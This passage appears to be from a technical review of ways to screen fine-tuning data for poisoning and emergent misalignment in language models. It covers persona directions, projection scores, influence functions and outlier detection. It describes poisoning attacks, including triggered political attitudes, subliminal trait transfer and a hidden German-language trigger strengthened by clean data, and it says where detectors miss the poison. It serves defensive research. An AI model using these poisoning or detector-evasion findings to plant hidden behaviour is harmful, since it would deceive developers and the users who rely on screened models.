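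Questioning the trained models was more informative than screening the data. A judge model that read the answers flagged every test of the models with a pro-Reagan attitude as suspicious, but also 30% of tests of an unpoisoned model. It did much worse when the attack made the attitude appear only after a trigger, flagging between 0% and 80% of tests, depending on the model.

### Why the test is only partial

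Draganov and colleagues ran the four outlier methods on vectors from all-MPNet-v2, rather than on activations of the model trained on the poison. This separate text-embedding model gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and it was not trained on the poisoned data. A general-purpose text embedding is a better summary than the raw pixels on which spectral signatures failed in 2018, but here too no training had amplified the poison's signal, and the poisoned rows were meant to look ordinary. The experiment is therefore good evidence against screening this kind of data by textual similarity, but it provides little evidence about the trained model's own representations.

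The main datasets were also wholly poisoned, whereas outlier methods need a clean majority. Better vectors probably would not have changed the result, because every row the filter kept would still have been poisoned.

The strength of the attitude depended more on the share of poisoned rows than on their number. In a separate experiment, 2,000 poisoned rows mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Draganov and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on language models, which found that the absolute number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor takes hold. If the share is what matters, a filter that removed much of the poison from a mostly clean file could weaken the attitude considerably, but the outlier methods removed too little to test this.

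In another attack, most of the data was clean, although the detectors again worked on text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack on developers who collect training examples from the public. The experiment mixed 100 poisoned examples into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples, then applied three text anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best one, a detector that used only the responses, had an F1 of 0.378 and missed most of them. A clean majority is therefore not enough for detection when the poisoned text resembles the ordinary examples.

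Draganov and colleagues did not try persona scoring, which looks for a trait the developer has named and so does not need most of the data to be clean.

### A steering vector that taught less than expected

Draganov and colleagues did, however, run an experiment with a steering vector, a closely related tool. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it generates text, to push its output towards some trait. They computed theirs much as one computes a persona direction, by averaging middle-layer activations over 500 prompts, once with the favourable attitude and once without, and subtracting one average from the other.

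They then had the steered model write 10,000 responses, which express the attitude openly. For example, one pro-Catholic response about protecting animal habitats praises God's design. After training on such data, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2 named the target or a close relative (such as Christianity for Catholicism) in fewer than 20% of answers in most settings, and never in more than 26%. For Catholicism, the rates were 86% and 92% after training on innocuous-looking data from a model prompted to hold the attitude.

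Draganov and colleagues call this result confusing, since one would expect the more blatant data to have a larger effect. The steered datasets were smaller than the main ones and were written by a smaller model, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. But the rates stayed low when the researchers tried a larger model, other layers and other targets.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that data from a steered model can pass on a trait when the same model writes the data and learns from it. They first studied prompted models that wrote number sequences unrelated to the trait. Removing the steering direction from the writing model's activations while it produced the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer, and steering that model without any prompt caused some transfer. The effect depended on details specific to one model,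 and directions from one model were of little use for judging text written by another.

This may be part of the explanation, because in the main steering experiment one model wrote the data and different models learned from it. It cannot explain why the effect of the prompted data transferred so easily from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1, which a different company built. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn shared associations between subtle wording and particular subjects during their initial training, so data written by one model can influence another. If they are right, their steering vector failed to reproduce whatever wording carries the attitude, even though it produced obviously biased text. Like the steering vector, a persona direction is a difference between two averages, and it is untested whether projecting the prompted rows onto one would have revealed them.

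## Persona directions: scoring data against a trait named in advance

In persona scoring, the developer first names a trait, then finds the corresponding direction in the model's activations and measures how far each training example lies along it. The 2018 methods and SPECTRE instead search the suspect data for whatever stands out.

Runjin Chen (not the Chen who worked on activation clustering), Andy Arditi and three colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which builds on their work, summarises the underlying finding that the size of a model's shift along a persona direction during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows. The original team therefore proposed projecting training data onto these directions to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. Several groups have since re-run the procedure and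 documented its details.

### From a trait's name to a direction

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the procedure:

1. Give a strong language model the trait's name and a description, and have it write pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message). One prompt in each pair brings the trait out and the other suppresses it.
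2. Have the target model answer questions under both prompts.
3. Record the target model's activations at a given layer and average them over the tokens of each response.
4. Average these vectors over the responses that show the trait and over those that don't, and subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.
5. Repeat this for other layers and keep the direction from the layer where steering works best.

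For a response *i*, let **a**ᵢ be its average activation at the chosen layer, and let *S*⁺ and *S*⁻ be the sets of responses with and without the trait. The persona direction is

**v** = (1/|*S*⁺|) Σ **a**ᵢ − (1/|*S*⁻|) Σ **a**ⱼ

where *i* runs over *S*⁺ and *j* over *S*⁻. Dividing **v** by its length doesn't change how it ranks examples, so the formulas below assume that it has length 1.

Suppose one of the questions asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A decent reply says to return it, and an evil one says to keep the cash and hand back the empty wallet. Both replies are about the same subject, so their activations have much in common. *SYNC* (2026) explains that averaging the differences over many such pairs cancels what the two replies share and leaves the persona direction. That direction also includes anything else that regularly differs between the two groups,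 such as brevity or bluntness if the evil replies were always shorter or blunter.

A model told to be evil may still give decent advice, so researchers filter the responses before averaging them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) crosses 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction and keeps only the responses that a judge model scores above 50 out of 100 for both the intended persona and coherence. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) keeps a pair of responses only when the one meant to show the trait scores at least 50 for it and the other scores below 50.

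The judge seems reliable enough for this job. Human raters agreed with it in 91% of 310 comparisons, although these were easy ones, each pairing a response that it had scored below 20 with one that it had scored above 70. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also swapped in a different judge model, and the new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old ones. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

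The choice of prompts matters much more. The same researchers elicited "evil" from a base model, which is a language model before its developers train it to be an assistant. They used three kinds of prompts, which described an evil character, gave dialogue for him, or told stories about malicious people. The three directions had cosine similarities below 0.5 with each other. Steering with each one raised the judge's evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points from a baseline below 2, but they brought out different kinds of evil. The dialogue direction, for instance, produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. So "evil" covers several directions, and the developer's prompts determine which of them the score measures.

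A developer also has to choose a layer. Like the original team, Kowal and colleagues use layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses a layer about halfway through each model. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) cites earlier work showing that steering effects vary substantially with the layer and the token position, so copying someone else's layer is risky.

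Choosing a layer by its steering effect is also not ideal for screening, because the layer that steers best may not be the one where bad training examples score highest. *DataShield* (2026), which screens for examples that weaken a model's refusals, tests layers more directly. The researchers ranked the data at different layers, fine-tuned models on the 1,000 riskiest or the 1,000 safest examples, and measured how often harmful requests then succeeded.

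### When the model will not supply examples

The procedure needs the target model to produce the trait on request. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, ran it for 53 traits on two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so the researchers had nothing to average. They instead extracted the direction from a fine-tuned variant of the model and transferred it to the original, where it did steer behaviour. Developers of well-behaved models may still find it hardest to build scores for the traits they most want to screen out.

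Directions could also come from an older copy of the model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B, which are copies that developers save during training. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of its initial training, and these early directions still steered the finished assistant. The method worked less well for Apertus-8B, where "evil" directions from most of the checkpoints had almost no effect on the assistant version. Few developers who fine-tune someone else's model have its early checkpoints.

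### Random directions and shuffled labels

Subtracting one average from another always gives some direction, even when the two groups of responses don't really differ. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore compared their persona directions with two controls. The first was a direction drawn at random. For the second, the shuffled control, they took the same filtered responses that had produced the real direction, flipped each response's label with probability one half, and recomputed the difference of averages. They then steered OLMo-3 with each direction at the same layer and strength, testing four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) on five checkpoints, with three random draws for each control.

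Both controls changed the trait scores only slightly. At every checkpoint where the researchers could extract a real direction, it moved the scores 3 to 10 times as far as the controls did. For sycophancy, the real direction raised the judge's score by as much as 42.5 points, while the controls lowered it in 8 of 10 cases.

The shuffled control shows that an arbitrary split of these responses would not have produced a direction that steers, but it can't show that the direction captures only the trait. If evil replies were also blunter than decent ones, shuffling the labels would mix both qualities across the two groups, and the real direction would outperform the control even if it partly captured bluntness.

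Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar control on directions from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break a model's activations into many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that became more active when fine-tuning made a model misaligned, and chose those whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. Steering with the chosen features produced coherent misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average in three models, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for fifty random features from the same pool. Only a fifth of the chosen features had any such effect, and how far fine-tuning had moved a feature did not correlate with how well it steered.

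These experiments all add a direction to the activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes. In screening, the developer instead measures an example's position along the direction and infers what the example will teach. Success at steering is only indirect evidence that a direction will work for screening. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a "reckless advisor" direction that steered its model well but tracked confident, concrete instructions more than harm, and separated poisoned from benign examples only weakly.

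### Projection and projection difference

Let *x* be a training prompt, *y* the training response, and **a**(*x*, *y*) the average activation over the response's tokens. The plain score is the projection

**v**·**a**(*x*, *y*)

The projection difference also uses *y*′, the response that the model itself gives to *x* before fine-tuning:

**v**·[**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)]

The difference matters because a model learns little from training on a response similar to what it would have written anyway. As an example, we can use the rudeness direction from earlier, **v** = (0.6, 0.8), and three training responses.

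| What the prompt asks for | Training response | Its projection | Model's own response | Its projection | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a spreadsheet | (3, 5), rude | 5.8 | (1, 2), polite | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| An insult comic's routine | (5, 4), rude | 6.2 | (5, 3.5), rude | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| An insult comic's routine | (2, 2), polite | 2.8 | (5, 3.5), rude | 5.8 | −3.0 |

Plain projection ranks the rude comedy routine as the worst example, although the model already writes rude comedy when asked. The projection difference is highest for the rude spreadsheet reply, which would teach the model to be rude where it is now polite. It is negative for the polite routine because that example pulls the model away from rudeness.

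Kowal and colleagues argue that plain projection gives high scores to data resembling what the model already produces, although fine-tuning on such data would have little effect. They suspect this is why projection difference did best on two of their datasets when they screened for sycophancy in training data for Qwen2.5-7B, which was already somewhat sycophantic. The baseline probably also helps with the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had users request for teaching purposes. The model would presumably write insecure code on request too, so the projection difference should be small.

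The baseline is slow to compute because the model has to write a response to every prompt in the dataset. *DataShield* avoids this by using the activation at the prompt's last token instead of the average over a generated response. According to Lambert, the projection at that token predicts how strongly the model will express the trait in its reply, which gives the shortcut some support. But the two activations being subtracted now come from different positions in the text, which adds an offset to the score. An offset that is the same for every example doesn't affect the ranking, but if it differs between, say, coding and medical prompts, the score will partly measure the topic.

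### How the score relates to influence functions

An influence function estimates how much some behaviour would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. For a behaviour φ and a training example *z*, the standard formula is

influence(*z*) = −∇φᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

∇*L*(*z*) is the gradient of the loss on *z*, the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The gradient ∇φ is the direction that increases the behaviour fastest. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss over the whole dataset curves. Its inverse adjusts for how much each weight change affects the loss on the rest of the training data.

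Kowal and colleagues take the behaviour to be the model's projection onto **v** on a test prompt, and call the result Concept Influence. They then simplify it in stages until only the projection difference is left. (They drop the minus sign early on. It stays in the steps below, because it makes the final sign come out right.)

1. **Set the Hessian to the identity matrix.** The influence becomes −∇φ·∇*L*(*z*), a plain dot product of two gradients. This ignores how the rest of the data constrains the weights. Other researchers have made the same approximation, with mixed results.
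2. **Rewrite both gradients in terms of activations.** This step is exact. Let *J* be the matrix that records how each activation at the layer changes with each weight, for a given input, and let **g** be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, the influence is −**v**ᵀ*M***g**, where *M* = *J*(test) *J*(train)ᵀ. *M* is the cross-example kernel, which converts a push on the training example's activations into the resulting push on the test prompt's.
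3. **Set the kernel to the identity matrix.** The influence becomes −**v**·**g**, and the test prompt drops out of the formula.
4. **Replace −g with a difference of activations.** If the training response is unlike what the model would write, the loss gradient should be large, and reducing the loss should move the activations from those of the model's own response towards those of the training response. Substituting **a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′) for −**g** gives the projection difference.

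Dropping the model's own response as well leaves the plain projection.

A developer worried about emergent misalignment loses the most by setting the kernel to the identity, because the kernel describes whether training on insecure code will change the model's activations when a user asks about their marriage. Using the identity amounts to assuming that each training example's effect on activations carries over in full to every later prompt. A bad maths solution and a piece of malicious advice that project equally far onto the persona direction therefore get the same score, even if only the advice changes how the model behaves elsewhere.

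Replacing the gradient is a heuristic, and Kowal and colleagues give no bound on the error from this or the other steps. Their derivation therefore shows what the projection difference assumes, but not how accurate it is. They also compared scores on four datasets. The methods that use a persona direction, including the full Concept Influence, generally agreed with each other more than the projection scores agreed with ordinary influence functions. They conclude that the two families measure different notions of influence, so calling projection difference an approximate influence function slightly overstates the similarity.

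Vetter and colleagues have evidence that data can strongly activate the features for a trait without instilling that trait in fine-tuning. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the features that control misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on prompts and responses that a language model had written from the same content did. Ranking by activation resembles the plain projection, with no baseline, so the result applies most directly to that score. Web stories also differ in form from an assistant's replies, and a model may learn to tell stories about villains without behaving like one itself.

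These simplifications make scoring faster. On 1,000 examples, Kowal and colleagues measured 57 seconds for plain projection, 142 seconds for projection difference, 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence and 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. The times for Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions exclude computing the inverse Hessian. At the same rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours by plain projection, 39 hours by projection difference and 13 and a half days by Concept Influence. The projection methods also run on the model before fine-tuning, so the developer can screen the data without training on it first.

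### Rare poison and a fixed direction

Spectral signatures computes its direction from the suspect data, so the poison must be common enough to affect the data's variance. A persona direction comes from responses that the developer collected separately, so it doesn't depend on how many bad examples the fine-tuning data contains.

Suppose a file contains 10,000 responses, and the bad examples lie 8 standard deviations from the good ones. If the good examples varied equally in every direction, the 2018 lemma would apply with 10% of the file bad, but not with 1%. Now suppose the good examples have twice the standard deviation in some unrelated direction, such as length or topic, so their variance there is 4 instead of 1.

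| Share of bad examples | Variance towards the bad examples | Variance in the unrelated direction | What spectral signatures measures | Bad examples caught along an ideal persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | Distance towards the bad examples | 99.997% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 4 | Length or topic | 99.997% |

The variance in the direction of the bad examples is 1 + 64e(1 − e), where e is their share of the file. At 10%, this exceeds the unrelated variance of 4, and spectral signatures finds the right direction. Below about 5% it does not, and the method ranks the examples by length or topic, which does not help identify the bad ones. Whitening, as in SPECTRE, would reduce the unrelated variance to 1 and give the right direction the largest variance again, though at 1% it would be only 1.6 times the unrelated variance.

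The last column assumes that the persona direction points straight at the bad examples and that the developer sets the threshold halfway between the two groups. At either share, the detection rate is then 99.997% and the false-positive rate is 0.003%, so the developer would discard less than one good example on average.

Scoring against a fixed direction also does not require most of the examples to be clean. If every response in a file were equally malicious, nearly every projection difference would be well above zero.

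The direction along which a set of data varies most is sometimes nearly the same as a direction chosen in advance. Lambert describes a study in which Christina Lu and colleagues extracted directions for more than 275 characters, including teachers, engineers and tricksters, and found that they varied most in how much they resembled the model's default assistant. They also computed a direction for this trait by subtracting the average for the characters from the average for the assistant. In three models, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. Lu and colleagues used the subtraction method to define their "Assistant Axis" because the direction of greatest variation might be something else in another model. Their data consisted of characters, so resemblance to the assistant had a good chance of being the main source of variation.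 A small amount of malice in a large file of coding answers would be much less likely to be the main source.

A developer who fixes the direction in advance can't discover one from the data. The bad examples might differ from the good ones in ways that have little to do with the named trait. The gap in scores is the full gap multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the persona direction and the line from the good examples to the bad ones. If the cosine is 0.5, about the highest that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found between their versions of "evil", the 8 standard deviations shrink to 4. The halfway threshold then catches 97.7% of the bad examples and flags 2.3% of the good ones. At a cosine of 0.1, the gap is 0.8 and the AUC is about 0.71. At right angles, the score is no better than guessing.

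When the gap is smaller, the rarity of bad examples matters again. With a cosine of 0.5, screening a file that contains 1,000 bad examples produces 977 correct flags and about 205 false ones. With 100 bad examples, it produces 98 correct flags and about 225 false ones, so roughly 70% of the examples the developer discards are good.

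## How well persona scores predict what data will teach

A persona score measures how the model represents a training example before fine-tuning, but developers want to know how training on that example will change the model. Researchers test how well the scores predict this change by comparing them with known labels or by filtering the data and retraining. The best results for persona scores so far come from retraining.

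### Filtering by score and retraining

Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad. The bad halves contained conspiratorial opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the mixtures and had a judge model score the results for evil and sycophancy from 0 to 100. Then they ranked the examples by each scoring method, removed those at the top or bottom, and fine-tuned again.

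In every setting, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait, and training on only the highest-scoring ones increased it. Training on the top 10% to 20% could make a model more evil than training on the full mixture. With insecure code, Qwen's evil score was about 1 after training on the full mixture and about 10 after training on a subset chosen by score.

The methods differed most on the maths data. Concept Influence, which combines a persona direction with gradients, was the best method for evil in Qwen on all four datasets. The two projection scores beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice but did much worse on maths, where plain projection sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples and projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. For sycophancy in Qwen, projection difference beat influence functions on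 every dataset. In Llama, the methods that use a persona direction beat influence functions for both traits.

The maths result is what we would expect from the derivation of the projection difference. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activations lie no further along the "evil" direction than those of a correct one. But training on wrong sums can still make a model more evil, and the gradients carry some information about this that the projection discards. Kowal and colleagues conclude that projection is good enough when the training data resembles the situations in which the trait will appear, and that gradient methods are safer when it does not. In emergent misalignment, the training data by definition does not resemble those situations.

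The researchers also tried real data, the English part of OpenAssistant, which consists of conversations written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of the conversations are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. Plain projection gave the best result of any method. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest, the model still scored 67 on conversation, and its evil score was 0.8. This is encouraging, but the whole effect is less than two points on a scale of 100. Part of the drop may also come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

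Filtering has worked less well on real data elsewhere. *Correct, Don't Delete* cites an experiment in which Dohun Lee and colleagues ranked the fine-tuning documents of the open model OLMo 3 by several attribution methods and removed the top 10% or 25%. For six of seven behaviours, this did no better than removing documents at random. The same methods did remove emergent misalignment when the data was an artificial mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat. Success on a mixture of two such different sources is therefore weak evidence that filtering will work on data whose faults were not added deliberately.

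### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

There is good reason to expect persona scores to carry some information about what data will teach, because narrow fine-tuning seems to act on features the model already has. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning amplifies features for traits such as mockery and manipulation, while suppressing features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering the other way brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

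Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response after two different prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four domains, including code and sports. The subspaces spanned by these directions overlapped across domains 657 times as much as random subspaces would.

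Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting this subspace out of its activations at every step. The model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time without the projection and never with it. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers.

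These effects are large and the controls are sensible, but the results come from one model, and the projection also stopped that model from learning the bad advice itself. The projection may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, including an emergently misaligned one. The experiment shows that the subspace affects what the model becomes, but it doesn't show that a developer can predict the outcome from the data, as screening would require.

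Another of Nadaf's measurements suggests how hard it can be to interpret such scores. Nadaf computed how strongly the first training step on a dataset pushes the model towards misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Insecure code pushed harder than the same code with an educational request in 69% of the groups of test questions, though the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. But harmless chat pushed harder than insecure code, and insecure code with its structure scrambled pushed harder still. Although this score comes from gradients rather than projection onto a persona direction, it separated better data from worse only when the content was the same.

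Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction of misalignment that transfers between misaligned models. They argue that the effect of the fine-tuning that misaligned these models is fundamentally different from a change of persona. In their account, how evil an answer is depends on how close the test question lies to the training data in the original model's representations. Closer questions got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

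Nadaf, by contrast, found that three separately fine-tuned models had shifted in nearly the same direction. But all three had learned to give reckless advice, about medicine, finance or extreme sports, so the shared direction may represent a reckless adviser rather than a generally villainous persona. If Li and colleagues are right, a persona score leaves out half of what determines the outcome, because it doesn't account for which questions users will ask.

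### A direction that steers but hardly sorts

*Correct, Don't Delete* tested a persona direction on the same base model that Nadaf used, with a dataset of 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and 6,849 ordinary chat conversations. The direction, called "reckless advisor", came from the standard procedure of contrasting prompts. Adding it to the original model raised a judge's score for reckless advice by 12.8 points out of 100, and subtracting it from the poisoned model lowered the score by 9.2 points.

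Projection onto the direction was a poor way to find the bad advice, separating the poisoned examples from the benign ones with an AUC of only 0.615. The direction tracked confident, concrete instructions, which good advice also contains. The change that fine-tuning made to the model was also nearly orthogonal to the direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03, compared with 0.014 for a random direction.

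A language model that read the examples identified the poisoned ones far better than the persona direction did. Of the 685 examples it rated most harmful, 684 were poisoned. If the projection scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 480 of the 685 examples that the persona direction ranked highest would be poisoned. The comparison favours the language model, however, because the bad advice in this dataset is easy to spot, and persona scores are meant to help most with data that looks harmless.

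Finding the poisoned examples may also help less than expected. *Correct, Don't Delete* used the true labels to delete a random quarter of the poison, and the model's rate of misaligned answers fell from 28.5% to 26.8%, a change indistinguishable from chance with three training runs. Deleting half of the poison gave 26.3%. Replacing the bad answers with correct ones lowered the rate much more, to 19.5% for a quarter and 14.1% for half. Evidently some of the bad advice is enough to cause misalignment, so even a precise filter achieves little if it leaves half of the poison in place. Under the same bell-curve assumption, using the persona direction to delete half of the poison would also discard about a third of the good data.

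An AUC doesn't show whether a score is useful, because it treats all bad examples as equally harmful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, which made 45% of its answers misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data made almost no difference. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55%. In a further test on an even mix of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, identified the bad advice with an AUC of 0.9998. Estimated influence had an AUC of only 0.9171, but filtering by it changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard did.

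A score can separate good examples from bad almost perfectly and still miss which bad examples do the most damage. *Correct, Don't Delete* evaluated its persona direction by AUC and did not retrain on the examples the direction picked out, so the direction might rank examples by effect better than it sorts them by label. The paper's results with other scores give little reason to expect this. Its best influence score predicted the effect of removing groups of examples with a rank correlation of 0.87 on the ten groups used to develop it, but −0.05 on twenty new ones. Even the true labels had a correlation of only 0.04 on the new groups, probably because random groups contain similar amounts of poison and retraining is noisy.

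### Falsehood without harm

Data with nothing harmful in it is harder to filter. *Knowingly Wrong* fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but innocuous answers about maths, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, using five datasets of increasing wrongness for each subject. A mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. With the maths datasets, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst.

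The researchers used the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to project all twenty datasets onto eight persona directions before any fine-tuning. Within every subject, the scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased with how wrong the answers were. The median rank correlation for dishonesty was 0.80. A developer comparing two batches of maths answers could have used these scores to tell which batch was worse, even though neither contains anything a content filter would flag.

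A second experiment separated the falsity of the data from its effect on the model. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and wrote two datasets that contradicted them. For the "instructed-false" answers, they told a model to answer based on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive-false" answers, they described a world in which the claim was true, with its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They deleted these instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

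Both datasets taught the model to state the false fact, but the instructed version made it more misaligned on 11 of the 12 facts, and on all 12 with a second set of test questions. The researchers attribute the difference to training the model to say what it does not believe. They used a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to measure how strongly the fine-tuned model still represented the true fact as true. Under the instructed version, the more strongly it did so, the more misaligned it was, with a correlation of 0.96 across the facts.

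Persona scores did not show which version was worse. The researchers scored both versions for seven of the facts and compared each with a matching dataset that stated the truth. Both versions scored higher than the truthful data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, and by similar amounts. Only sycophancy was reliably higher for the instructed version on all seven facts, by between 0.24 and 0.56 standard deviations. "Evil" and callousness, which a developer would probably check first, tended to be higher for the version that did less harm.

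The researchers doubt that a developer could use the sycophancy score instead, because the instruction to assert a claim without qualification already asks for compliance, and the score may be detecting that manner of writing. The probe would not help before fine-tuning either, because surviving belief exists only after training, and the model's prior belief in a fact is the same whichever version it is about to read.

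Some methods can search for traits that nobody has named in advance, but unlike persona scores, they require the developer to train on the suspect data first, as the 2018 methods also do. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a very small story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared. They then compared the model's internal features before and after training and kept the new ones, without using any knowledge of the trigger or the hostile text. Ranking the training examples by these features gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946. This measure is similar to AUC, and guessing would have given about 0.5 here.

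### From single examples to whole datasets

An AUC of 0.615 sounds useless, and for judging single examples it nearly is. For judging a whole dataset, it can be plenty. Suppose that the scores of good and bad examples follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the bad ones are higher on average by δ standard deviations. Then

AUC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.615 gives δ ≈ 0.41. A developer who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% sets the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the good average, which is 1.23 above the bad one, and catches only about 11% of the bad examples.

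Averaging many scores makes the shift easier to detect because it reduces the random variation but leaves the shift intact. The average of *n* scores has a standard error of 1/√*n*, or about 0.032 for 1,000 examples. If all 1,000 are bad, their average lies 0.41/0.032, or about 13 standard errors, above that of good data, which is too large a gap to attribute to chance.

In most suspect files, only some of the examples are bad. If a share *e* of the examples is bad, the average shifts by 0.41*e* standard deviations. The table gives this shift in standard errors.

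| Share of bad examples | Shift in the average of 1,000 examples | Examples needed for a shift of 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 standard errors | 53 |
| 50% | 6.5 standard errors | 211 |
| 10% | 1.3 standard errors | about 5,300 |
| 1% | 0.13 standard errors | about 526,000 |

A weak persona score can expose a file that is bad throughout, such as a synthetic dataset from a misaligned model, but not a few hundred poisoned examples in a large file. Spectral signatures and activation clustering address the second case.

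The calculation also assumes that the developer knows what good data of the same kind would score, which is a much less safe assumption than that scores are normally distributed. In *Knowingly Wrong*, the four subjects had different baselines, and sports answers scored below average for dishonesty however wrong they were. When the researchers pooled all twenty datasets, the correlation between the dishonesty score and measured misalignment fell to 0.05. The correlation was 0.55 for overconfidence and 0.78 for machiavellianism, but the highest of several traits' correlations on twenty datasets will be high partly by chance. If sports questions score 0.4 standard deviations lower than maths questions for reasons unrelated to truth, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of that gap.

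A developer can reduce the problem by comparing the data with a matched baseline, such as the true datasets in *Knowingly Wrong* or the model's own responses, which the projection difference uses. Matched true datasets are rarely available, since a developer who had a trustworthy version of the data would train on that instead. The model's own responses are always available, but they correct only for what the prompt brings out in the model.

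Work on forecasting supports the idea that datasets are easier to judge than individual examples. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions of the form "Would fine-tuning this model on this dataset significantly increase this bad behaviour?" In its best forecaster, a language model reads part of the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with two base rates, without using activations. The forecaster reached an AUC of 0.801 on new datasets and stronger models than any it had learned from. Frontier language models asked the question directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

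The forecaster relied almost entirely on the dataset's strongest push towards any of the 16 bad behaviours, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of behaviours that actually increased. If the same is true of persona scores, a developer worried about sycophancy should also check the scores for other traits, because general badness in the data may predict sycophancy better than sycophantic text does.

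Chen, Lee and colleagues then used these forecasts to remove individual examples from 1,000 ordinary chat conversations. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered data produced the least misalignment in all four fine-tuned models, with one tie. In open-ended audits of GPT-4.1, the concern score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training on all of it, a difference within the margin of error. The results were mixed compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. The researchers suggest one reason may be that the forecasts are for whole datasets, while filtering requires decisions about single examples.

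### When clean data strengthens the poison

Averages have another weakness, which calibration can't fix. Mixing in clean data lowers a dataset's average score, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where it increases the danger.

In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 5,000 number sequences under an instruction to answer only in German. The sequences contained no German, and every prompt mentioned the name Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these sequences alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 sequences that the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training steps on the 5,000 poisoned sequences alone did not have this effect.

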